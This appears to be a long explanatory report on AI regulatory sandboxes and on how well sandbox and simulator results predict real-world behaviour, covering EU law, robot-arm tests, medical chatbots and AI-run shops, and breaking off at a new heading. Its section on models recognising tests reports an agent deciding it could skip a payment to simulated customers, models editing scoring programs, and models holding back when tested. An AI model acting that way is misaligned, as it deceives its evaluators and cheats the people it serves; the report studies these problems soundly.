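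In July 2026, nine days before the old deadline, the EU published an amendment to its AI Act that gives countries until 2 August 2027 to set up a sandbox. A country can also share a sandbox with others or join an existing one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows the EU's AI Office to run its own sandbox for systems it supervises directly, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group.

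Companies that join a sandbox remain liable for any damage they cause to others, but they face no fines under the AI Act if they follow the sandbox plan and the authority's advice in good faith. This protection may have limited value, because most of the Act's duties begin only when a product goes on the market, after sandbox testing. It also covers fines under other laws, such as data protection, if the authority responsible for that law helped to supervise the test. Lawyers may dispute whether the AI Act can bind those authorities in this way.

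Article 59 lets companies reuse personal data in a sandbox, but only under strict conditions and only to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest in areas such as health, energy and transport. One condition is that the processing must not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024). A company could use old patient records to develop a program that detects disease, but could not use that processing to decide how to treat the same patients. This rule protects the patients, but it also means the test will not show how the program's results would change their care.

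Some countries may run stricter sandboxes than others, and Marcelin warns that companies could pick the least strict. The Act may strengthen this incentive, because taking part in any country's sandbox must have the same legal effect throughout the EU. The European Commission has drafted common rules partly to keep national sandboxes from diverging.

#### Testing outside a sandbox

A company can also test a high-risk system in real conditions without joining a sandbox. It submits a plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. The test can last up to six months and may be extended by six more, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*. Participants must first give informed consent, according to the rules in Mishcon de Reya's copy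 of *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*.

Treating a regulator's silence as approval helps companies whose applications go to overworked officials. It also means that a test involving real people could start before any official has read the plan, which is most likely where staff are scarce.

This route originally covered uses such as recruitment, education and biometrics. The 2026 amendment extended it to AI in many products that have their own EU safety laws. The new *Article 60a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also lets member states permit similar tests for further products, including cars, aircraft and tractors. The wider rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*. Tests on the public can therefore begin in a country a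 year before it has to open a sandbox.

### British and American proposals to suspend rules

Two proposals from autumn 2025 would go further than the EU by suspending rules during a test. The British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, where companies could test AI products while the authorities temporarily relaxed particular regulations. The government ruled out relaxing some protections, including workers' rights, and asked the public for evidence. In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let a company apply through the White House's science office for a two-year waiver from a federal regulation, renewable for up to ten years in total.

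Temporary waivers make sense when an old rule forbids something harmless, for example by requiring a human signature on a form that no human needs to read. They are harder to justify when the rule protects people from the risk the company wants to study. A ten-year waiver is also hard to call a test, because by its end the product would have an established market and many people would depend on it.

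### Do sandboxes improve safety?

There is better evidence on the commercial effects of regulatory sandboxes than on their safety effects. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* finds little empirical research on whether sandboxes work. Studies link financial sandboxes to more venture investment in financial technology, and participating firms seem to reach the market sooner. Policymakers have reported mixed results on whether sandboxes increase competition.

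Even the investment figures are hard to interpret, since regulators choose firms that look promising and investors may favour the same ones. To find out whether a sandbox caused the difference in investment, a regulator could choose at random among equally suitable applicants and follow both the accepted and rejected firms for several years. It could also learn something about safety by recording complaints, accidents and recalls. The Airlock had 44 unsuccessful applicants in its second phase, so it had many companies to compare, though their products varied widely.

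The MHRA paid an outside research agency, Woodnewton, to evaluate the second phase of its programme. Woodnewton interviewed and surveyed participants and observed some of the activities. Participants liked the programme, especially the chance to talk openly with the regulator, though some found the workshops too theoretical. They most consistently asked for the programme to produce clearer rules. Technical experts thought testing should take six to twelve months, but the whole engagement had lasted six. These findings don't measure whether patients are safer, and it was probably too early to tell.

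The stronger argument for sandboxes is that regulators learn from them. MHRA officials could have guessed that a note-taking program might drift into diagnosis, but they learned from the Airlock that this could affect two notes in five. The second phase produced 31 recommendations, 13 of them addressed to the MHRA. Sandboxes also benefit small firms, which often can't afford specialist lawyers. About three-quarters of the second phase's applicants were micro or small enterprises.

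Staff time is the main resource a sandbox uses. The Airlock's pilot served four companies. Its teams met at least weekly, and the MHRA had to limit how many regulatory documents it reviewed in depth. With the same staff, an advice service could answer simple questions from hundreds of firms, though it could not have discovered what happened to TORTUS in live use. A regulator with few AI specialists might do best to keep its sandbox for questions that only a test can answer.

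Self-selection limits what the regulator can learn. Companies volunteer, and the Airlock required applicants to be ready for testing and to commit to working with the MHRA. A careless company, or one that suspects its product is unsafe, has little reason to apply. The problems found among volunteers may therefore be milder than those in the rest of the market.

Failures can also stay hidden. In the EU, an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the national authority agree. Authorities must publish annual reports, or extracts from them, that cover incidents and lessons learned, but these need not be detailed enough for another developer to avoid the same mistake. A regulator could publish a description of each fault and the conditions that triggered it, while leaving out the source code to protect companies' secrets.

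### Why taking part is not certification

A sandbox usually examines a few questions about a product, often because nobody yet knows how the requirements apply to it, so taking part does not certify that the product meets them. The MHRA accepted TORTUS into the Airlock to learn where note-taking ends and medical advice begins, not to judge whether hospitals should buy it. The agency's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) calls the tests and reports "only a snapshot" of the checks that companies carry out.

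EU law makes the same distinction. A company that follows the EU's harmonised technical standards gets a legal presumption that its product complies with the requirements they cover, but completing a sandbox gives no such presumption. Authorities must take the sandbox exit report "positively into account", which may speed up the compliance assessment but does not replace it. For most high-risk systems, the developer carries out that assessment itself, so the report may go into a file that no outsider checks before the product goes on sale.

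A sandbox result also applies to a particular version of the product. During the Airlock's second phase, the makers of PANProfiler compared version 1.0 with version 1.1, which had better data and performed better. They concluded that the update changed neither the product's purpose nor its risk, but they found no clear guidance on when an improvement is large enough to need a new assessment. A hospital that reads about PANProfiler's time in the Airlock would need to ask which version it is being offered.

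## How well does behaviour in a sandbox predict behaviour in use?

Sandbox tests are better at picking the best of several systems than at predicting how often a system will fail. The most direct evidence comes from paired tests, which compare the same system's results in a sandbox and in real conditions. The farm sites and regulators described above have done little of this, although the AI Airlock tested the note-taking program TORTUS both on a computer and in live use. Robotics has more paired tests, because a laboratory can copy one of its own tables in software and run the same robot arm at both. Under the weakest-link rule of Singh and colleagues, a claim about deployment needs evidence that sandbox results carry over to real use, which paired tests can provide.

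### What a paired test compares

A fair paired test uses the same version of each system, the same tasks and the same scoring in the sandbox and in use. Researchers can then compare the systems' scores, their rankings and the ways they fail.

A sandbox may rank systems correctly even if its scores are far from those in real use. Suppose three robot arms that load dishwashers break 1%, 2% and 3% of the plates in a simulator, and 10%, 20% and 30% in real kitchens. The simulator understates the breakages tenfold. Its ranking is still good enough for a restaurant that has already decided to buy one of the three. But a restaurant that can tolerate losing only one plate in 50 would buy the first arm because of its 1% score in the simulator, and would then lose one plate in ten.

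Most studies report Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which doesn't detect this error. It equals 1 whenever the results lie on a rising straight line, however steep, so the dishwasher simulator gets a perfect 1. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, adds a measure called mean bias error. If S_i is the simulated success rate in comparison i, R_i the real success rate and N the number of comparisons, then

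MBE = (1/N) Σ (S_i − R_i)

The simulated success rates for the three arms are too high by 9, 18 and 27 percentage points, so the mean bias error is 18 points.

Some ranking mistakes also matter more than others. Suppose three systems really succeed 80%, 78% and 40% of the time. A simulator that swaps the first two does little harm, but one that swaps the last two could lead a developer to choose a far worse system. Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order, is 0.5 in both cases. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed a measure that weights each mistake by the real difference in performance, called the mean maximum rank violation:

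MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j|, counting only pairs i, j that the simulator puts in the wrong order

Here N is the number of systems. The harmless swap scores about 0.01 and the harmful one 0.25, where 0 is best.

### Robot arms

The current line of paired tests for robot arms starts with SIMPLER, a simulator that Li and colleagues built in 2024. They wanted it to be realistic enough to compare control programs, but did not try to build an exact replica. They replayed recorded movements and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated arm followed the same path as the real one. They also put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

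Later researchers have made the scenes more realistic. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turn a few minutes of video into a simulated scene, usually in under an hour. *WorldComposer* (2026) also compares success rates in generated scenes with those in the real world. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) instead tests the same five control programs in three existing simulators. The table gives the correlation between simulated and real success.

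| Simulator | Study | Control programs | Size of the comparison | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | Li and colleagues | 6 | About 1,500 runs in the whole study | 0.92 |
| PolaRiS | Jain and colleagues | 4 | 6 scenes; 50 simulated and 20 real runs per program in each | 0.90 |
| WorldComposer | *WorldComposer* | 4 | 3 tasks | 0.91 |
| SIMPLER | *A Practical Recipe* | 5 | 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs, shared with the next two rows | 0.40 |
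| VLA-Arena | *A Practical Recipe* | 5 | As above | 0.73 |
| REALM | *A Practical Recipe* | 5 | As above | 0.79 |

SIMPLER appears twice, with very different results, probably partly because the studies tested different control programs. The six in the 2024 study included one from the very start of its training and one that had finished training, which almost any simulator could tell apart. The five in the 2026 study were all recent and fully trained, so they were probably harder to separate. The 2026 study also used other tasks and another robot, so the two figures do not measure exactly the same thing. Still, a high correlation for one set of programs is weak evidence that a simulator will rank the next set correctly.

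Small samples add to the uncertainty. The 2026 comparison had only five real runs per program for each combination of task and altered condition, so some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. Jain and colleagues compared only four programs in each scene. With four programs, unrelated scores would give a correlation of 0.81 or more about one time in ten. The lowest correlation across their six scenes was 0.81. Six correlations that high are unlikely to be luck, though they are not independent, because the same four programs appear in every scene.

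LIBERO, a simulated benchmark popular with robotics researchers, predicted real-world performance much less accurately in the same study. Nearly all the programs scored between 90% and 95% on it, although their real-world performance ranged from poor to good. LIBERO scores alone would have given a developer almost no basis for choosing between them.

#### Why simulators get the scores wrong

When a sandbox mispredicts how a robot will behave, the main cause is often that the simulated camera images differ from real ones. Jain and colleagues ran a real arm while giving its control program simulated images, and found that these differences caused most of the error. They could be as slight as a missing shadow between two objects.

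Making a simulator more realistic does not always improve its predictions. When Li and colleagues tested drawer-opening, the simulator's rank violation was 0.087 before they matched any of the images to reality. It rose to 0.142 when they matched the background and the drawer but not the arm, and fell to 0.050 when they matched all three. They suspect that a scene with inconsistent parts disrupts the programs' behaviour. They tested only three programs, so a single swap in the ranking could change these figures a lot.

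Another remedy is to adapt the control program to the simulator. Jain and colleagues gave each program brief extra training on about 350 simulated demonstrations from scenes outside the test, which improved the correlation. *A Practical Recipe* reports a similar gain, from 0.79 to 0.88 in REALM. In both studies, too much of this training made the simulator predict real performance less well. Also, a developer who ships the original program is relying on a test of a slightly different one.

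Some newer simulators learn from recordings to predict what the camera will see next, instead of calculating physics. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compares four kinds of control program on four tasks, with 20 starting positions per task. It reports that scores in the simulator correlated strongly with real-world scores and were slightly higher. But the starting positions were like those the simulator had learned from, so the test gives little idea of how it would handle unfamiliar ones. Jain and colleagues tried another such simulator on more varied scenes and found that it often hallucinated when the robot touched an object.

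Paired tests are still uncommon, partly because they take a lot of work. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) describes a large collection of simulated scenes made from existing robot videos, but checks it against reality on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two of the three programs succeeded in both settings, and the third failed in both. Checking the other scenes would have meant rebuilding the rooms in the videos, including the textures and camera positions.

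#### Success rates and accident rates

The correlations so far concern only success at a task. A robot arm can open a drawer and knock over a glass on the way, so safety is a separate matter. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) score task success and safety separately in *MANIGUARD*. In their main simulated tests, two programs succeeded in 32.0% and 31.8% of runs, but one broke the safety rules six percentage points more often.

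In one experiment, three programs attempted two tasks in simulation and on a real robot arm, with 360 runs in each setting. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.91. For safety violations it was 0.09, so the rate in simulation barely predicted the rate on the real arm.

The worst case was a task in a cluttered scene after the researchers moved the objects or changed the target's appearance. The simulator recorded no unsafe runs out of 90, while the real arm had 53. In the drawer task, under the same kinds of change, the simulated results also ranked the programs in the wrong order. The program with the fewest simulated violations (4 in 30 runs) had the most real ones (19), while the program with the most simulated violations (9) had the fewest real ones (4).

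Peng and colleagues matched the real scenes to the simulated ones only approximately. A human operator judged the real runs and an automatic monitor judged the simulated ones, so a stricter operator could explain part of the difference. The operator's strictness is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because the operator judged only 4 of 90 runs unsafe in the unaltered cluttered scene.

A low accident rate in simulation can also mean that the robot did nothing. In the main simulated tests, programs with no training on the tasks kept to the safety rules in 78% to 83% of runs, but in half to four-fifths of those safe runs they never touched any of the task's objects. Such a program might look much less safe on a real table if real camera images made it move.

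#### Kinds of failure

How a robot fails seems to carry over from simulation to the real world better than how often it fails. One program that Peng and colleagues tested sometimes knocked over an object in front of the drawer before opening it, both in the simulator and on the real arm. Someone who saw this happen in the simulator would have known to look for it on the real arm.

Simulators can also mislead developers about a system's main weakness. In the real-world tests in *A Practical Recipe*, unfamiliar objects caused the most trouble, followed by rearranged ones. REALM gave the same order for those two. In VLA-Arena, rearranged objects appeared to be by far the worst problem, so a developer using it might have spent months on the less serious fault. SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects.

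Li and colleagues made a more demanding check of this kind. In their simulator, a program called Octo-Base never succeeded with one version of the robot arm's colouring but succeeded 29.3% of the time with another, while a program called RT-1-X was less sensitive to the change. Nobody had tried this on a real robot, so they covered a real arm in gift-wrapping paper. Octo-Base was again more sensitive. This is better evidence than a correlation calculated afterwards, because the simulator result came before the real test.

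### Medical advice from chatbots

People are harder to simulate than tables. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested whether chatbots help the public decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might cause the symptoms.

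The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with a language model playing each patient.

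| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than those without. The difference between the groups in choosing a response was not statistically significant, and the control group had 1.76 times the odds of correctly naming a condition. A developer who had tested only the models would have expected the people with chatbots to do better.

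In conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about 66% to 73% of the time, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

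More errors arose after the model had given the right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were not good at picking out the correct ones. So a relevant condition came up in roughly two-thirds of conversations but in only about one-third of final answers.

Simulated patients reproduced some of this loss, but they did not show which scenarios people would struggle with. For choosing a response, each extra percentage point of accuracy in the simulation went with an extra 0.20 to 0.33 of a point among people, depending on the model, where a perfect guide would have given a full point. For naming a condition, there was no relationship. The simulated patients were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one.

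Bean and colleagues collected the human answers between August and October 2024, so the models are two years old and several generations behind those people use now. A newer chatbot may be better at asking for missing symptoms, and a newer model may simulate a patient more convincingly. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but thought it unclear whether their users would do better too. The old figures are therefore not a reliable measure of a current chatbot's accuracy. Even for newer models, a higher score when tested without users cannot show whether people will give the model the right information or follow its advice.

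The experiment was itself a kind of sandbox, because its participants were pretending to be ill and working from a written description. Someone with a real headache can answer a question that the description didn't cover, but may also be frightened or in too much pain to type. Bean and colleagues suggest testing chatbots in more realistic conditions once they do well in scenarios like these.

### A simulated shop and a real one

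Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, has tested AI agents in simulated and real shops. In its simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a vending machine. It writes to wholesalers and instructs a second agent that stands in for the person who fills the machine and collects the cash. The simulation generates the wholesalers' replies and the customers' purchases, and reports sales to the agent each morning.

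In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs staff stocked the shop and, without telling the agent, also played its wholesaler, so part of the real shop was still simulated.

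The shop lost money. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who quickly found that they could talk the agent into discounts. It also gave some items away. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and the agent sold the cubes at a loss. It turned down an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist.

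These failures came from conversation and unplanned requests. A simulated customer that only decides whether to buy can test whether an agent sets sensible prices, but it can't plead for a discount. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told PYMNTS (*AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*) that simulated tests miss how AI behaves under real economic and social pressure.

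The strangest episode is harder to attribute to customers. On 31 March the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what triggered this, but notes that parts of the set-up were deceptive. For example, the agent had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. A long simulation might have produced the same confusion.

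The agent refused requests for harmful substances, even when employees tried hard to make it misbehave. Its behaviour in the real shop therefore gave some reassurance about safeguards that earlier tests would have covered.

#### What improved

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. The agent could now see what each item had cost, search the web with a browser and keep customer records. It was instructed to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London.

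Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and had the same tendency to please, so the second was a poor check on the first.

Some weaknesses remained. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. After reports of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered to hire an employee as a security officer for less than California's minimum wage. During a vote to name the chief executive agent, the shopkeeper accepted an employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted. It then confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive,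 and announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive.

Anthropic thinks the compulsory checks were among the most effective changes, but it is difficult to say which change helped most because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the same period. Customers were also behaving differently, as many had grown tired of asking for discounts. To find new adversaries, Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the agent in their newsroom.

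This comparison is much looser than the ones with robot arms, because the real shop sold whatever its customers asked for and there was only one shop, compared with hundreds of runs in the sandbox. Its first customers also knew a lot about language models and enjoyed tricking them. Ordinary shoppers would probably put less pressure on the agent, though a shop open to the public might attract professional scammers.

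Andon Labs used what it had learned to improve the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a full simulated year, includes dishonest suppliers, and averages each model's score over five runs. *AutoVend* (2026), a more recent simulator from other researchers, gives an agent 20 vending machines in places such as factories and offices. It is built from real sales records, and its designers checked that simulated demand followed the patterns in them. That makes it a better test of stocking and pricing, but sales records don't include arguments about discounts, so it would probably miss much of what went wrong in the office.

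Andon Labs has moved towards real businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the office experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a sandbox than in use because it can sometimes tell that a situation is artificial. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". By contrast, a robot arm's control program probably behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

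An agent's belief that it is in a simulation can affect ordinary decisions. In a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs showed a message in which Claude Fable 5, running a simulated business, reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. According to AI Engineer's account of the talk, the tester cannot tell whether the agent would cheat a real customer or only one it believes to be imaginary.

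Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the tasks it takes to be real but in only 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

The rate is 10% in use, where the system takes every task to be real. Running more tests of the same kind would make the sandbox estimate more precise without correcting its error.

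A sandbox test can also make an agent look worse than it is. An agent that skips a payment because no real person will lose money may be more honest in an actual shop. Testers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always worse. A model can also mistake a real system for a test, which is more dangerous and is covered later, with failures of isolation.

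The problem is also hard to measure. A chart in the Andon Labs talk shows ratings, from 1 to 10, of how far several Claude models put their suspicions into words. These ratings miss any suspicion that a model doesn't write down, so a low rating is weak evidence that the model believed the situation was real. OpenAI was cautious about its own alignment tests (see the first section) partly because there were signs that GPT-6 Astra could tell when it was being tested.

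The talk suggested responding by making simulations more realistic or by putting the agents in the real world. The dishonest suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 and the sales records behind AutoVend add realism, which should make the tests more informative even if models still recognise them. But a simulation that matches real demand may still look artificial to an agent in other ways. For example, a made-up supplier has no past customers and no history on the web, and adding those takes work or weakens the sandbox's isolation.

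Testers can find out how much a model's behaviour on a particular task depends on recognising that it is being tested by giving it both a plain version of the task and a more lifelike one. A large change in behaviour between the two would be a reason to be wary of relying on either result. If nothing changed, that would be only mildly reassuring, since the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

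Andon Labs has mostly chosen to test agents in the real world. According to AI Engineer, it has put agents in charge of a store in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations. Petersson says that the agents running the store and the café advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and hired people. Testing in real businesses removes much of the doubt about whether an agent believes its customers are real. But people can lose wages or a job because of an agent's mistake, so this kind of test suits agents that have already done well in a simulation.

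### How serious is the gap?

The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that reliable safety testing before release has become harder since January 2025. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and more often exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

A model may appear more capable than it is if it exploits a loophole in the sandbox, for example by editing the program that scores it, or less capable if it recognises the test and holds back. A tester who finds and closes the loopholes may still not have stopped the model from holding back.

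Bengio and colleagues had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, so their warning deserves weight. However, it describes a trend and gives no figure for how far test results differ from real behaviour. It also concerns general-purpose models, whereas the successes in this section come mostly from robot arms moving rigid objects on tables, with control programs that have shown no sign of recognising a test. Jain and colleagues say that soft objects and complicated contact remain difficult even for robot arms.

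Sandbox results have sometimes carried over outside robotics as well. In live use, one of TORTUS's two safety mechanisms worked as it had in the virtual test, but the other made no significant difference.

NASA's use of a virtual rover suggests a way to avoid part of the problem. Claude wrote the route, and engineers tested the finished commands on a replica of the rover. Because the commands could not change between the replica and Mars, the engineers did not have to predict how Claude would behave there, and it made no difference whether Claude had recognised the exercise as a test. The replica still had to model rocks and wheels accurately. Developers could do the same with some software agents. For instance, an agent could write a change to a database, and developers could try it on a copy before applying exactly that change. This doesn't work for an agent that has to respond to people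 as it goes along, such as a shopkeeper or a medical chatbot.

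## Which failures appear only in the open world?

A sandbox can miss a failure because its builders left something out, or because the failure depends on contact with the outside world, which the sandbox is meant to prevent. Better testing can find failures of the first kind, such as those caused by fog that was missing from a simulated orchard. It can do much less about the second kind. For example, 4,000 farmers might take the same advice from an AI system and flood the market with onions, but a test can't include real farmers acting on the advice without putting the system into use.

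Open-world failures have at least six sources: rare events, conditions that nobody thought to test, people who adapt to the system, many copies of a system reacting together, systems that change what they measure, and harm that builds up slowly. A better sandbox would catch some of the failures from most of these sources.

### Rare events

Even a long series of clean tests leaves room for failures that matter. Suppose a machine fails with probability p each time it does a task, and the runs are independent. It then gets through n runs without failing with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

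(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons when keyhole surgery was growing quickly and some surgeons were reporting no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out only an injury rate above about 3%.

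If the team testing the invented orchard sprayer extends its 300 clean runs to 1,000, the upper bound on the failure rate falls to 0.3%. If the manufacturer sells 10,000 sprayers and each does one task a day, the tests are compatible with up to 30 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, but the tests can't establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30,000 clean runs, and one a year would take about 11 million. At a minute per run, the machine in the shed would need 21 years to complete those 11 million runs.

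The bound holds only if the test conditions match those in use. In the shed, the sprayer's computer receives its images directly, so no lens gets dirty. Suppose dried spray covers a camera lens in 1% of real tasks, and half of those tasks fail. The fleet would then fail 50 times a day, above the supposed limit of 30, and a million more runs in the shed would not reveal the problem.

The classic version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, on how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

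Since even good cars will sometimes be involved in a fatal crash, Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. That precision requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Safer cars would take even longer because they would have fewer deaths per mile.

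Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has almost reached the smaller figure. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. This is strong evidence about serious crashes on the streets where Waymo operates. However, the human benchmark leaves out freeways, and the cars use only city roads that have been mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). The comparison also combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not settle Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths. The cars drove these miles on public roads, so no company could have had this evidence before release.

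Kalra and Paddock's method assumes that nothing is known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, objects that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions. It suggests asking instead how much the driving adds to the engineers' existing confidence. Suppose the sprayer's engineers are 90% sure that it fails about once in 100,000 tasks, but see a 10% chance that a hidden defect makes it fail once in 200. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the probability of the defect drops to less than 0.1%.

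That is far more encouraging than the 3/n bound, but it depends on the engineers' 90% and on whether they thought of the right defect. The simpler calculation is still useful, according to the message, because people continue to claim high safety on far too little evidence.

### Conditions nobody listed

Two models can get the same score in a sandbox and behave differently outside it. Suppose everyone in a simulated orchard wears an orange jacket. One vision model learns to recognise the shape of a body, and another learns to recognise orange. Both find every person in the test, so the developer can't tell from the scores which one it has. In a real orchard, the model that relies on orange would miss a picker in a brown coat.

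Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test leave open which of several rules a model will learn. D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2020, and it persists. Training usually starts from random numbers, so a developer who trains the same program twice gets two slightly different models. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines the effect on medical imaging, where two such models may be about equally accurate in validation but differ substantially on unfamiliar data. A team that tests one model and finds it better than a rival's may have been lucky with its random numbers. The paper cites an estimate that 86% of studies on classifying medical images had more than a 5% chance of wrongly claiming an improvement. The estimate did not account for underspecification, so the true share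 may be higher.

Testers can look for the problem with stress tests. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, lists three kinds that D'Amour and colleagues described. Testers can score the model separately on different groups, such as adults and children, or test it on data from somewhere else, such as an orchard in another country. They can also change one detail and see whether the model's answer changes. For example, turning the orange jackets brown would expose the bad sprayer model in minutes.

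A better sandbox can therefore catch a lot of underspecification, but someone has to suspect that a detail such as the jackets matters. Developers can reduce this guesswork by varying the simulated world at random, although Singh and colleagues point out that this tests only the features someone has chosen to vary.

Around the 4 July holiday in 2026, some Waymo cars in San Francisco sat in gridlock until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, California's motor vehicle department ordered the company off the state's freeways, which Waymo linked to recent encounters with construction zones (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). During a storm that same week, several cars got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets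 and caused traffic jams, and Waymo then paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

Waymo may well have tested for traffic jams, roadworks and floods, which are all easy to think of. But a list of conditions can still leave out the combination that causes trouble, such as a jam that lasts for hours and a battery that was low when it began. Ten conditions can be combined into 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and each condition can also vary in severity. After an incident, developers can add the combination to the sandbox and make sure that the next version copes with it. This protects against a repeat, but developers will find the combinations they haven't thought of only when those occur in the open world.

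### People and attackers who adapt

The people in a sandbox usually follow a script, while real people learn how a system behaves and exploit it. A driverless car has to stop for anyone in its path, and one that always does so will score well on a pedestrian test. But anyone can then trap the car by standing in front of it.

*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported a case of vandalism that left a passenger in a Waymo car "helpless and in grave danger". A human driver might have tried to get away. Engineers can't simply teach the car to push past people who threaten it, because it might then misjudge a harmless pedestrian and push past them too.

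Customers can adapt without meaning any harm, like the employees who talked the AI-run office shop into discounts. Attackers are harder to test for because they choose their method after seeing the defence. Suppose a filter stops 99 of the 100 attacks on a tester's list. A real attacker who can try all 100 will find the one that works, use it every time, and perhaps sell it to others. Almost every attack will then succeed until the developer notices, even though the filter scored 99% in testing. The 3/n bound does not apply here because the attacker deliberately picks the cases that the system gets wrong.

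Testers can get closer to real attacks by hiring skilled attackers, giving them several weeks, and letting them learn from each attempt. This is much better than using a fixed list of attacks. But a company might hire ten attackers, while thousands may attack a popular product. Hired attackers also stop when their contract ends, and they can't keep what they steal.

A sandbox can exaggerate the threat as well. In live use, for example, nobody was trying to trick the note-taking program TORTUS.

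### Many copies reacting together

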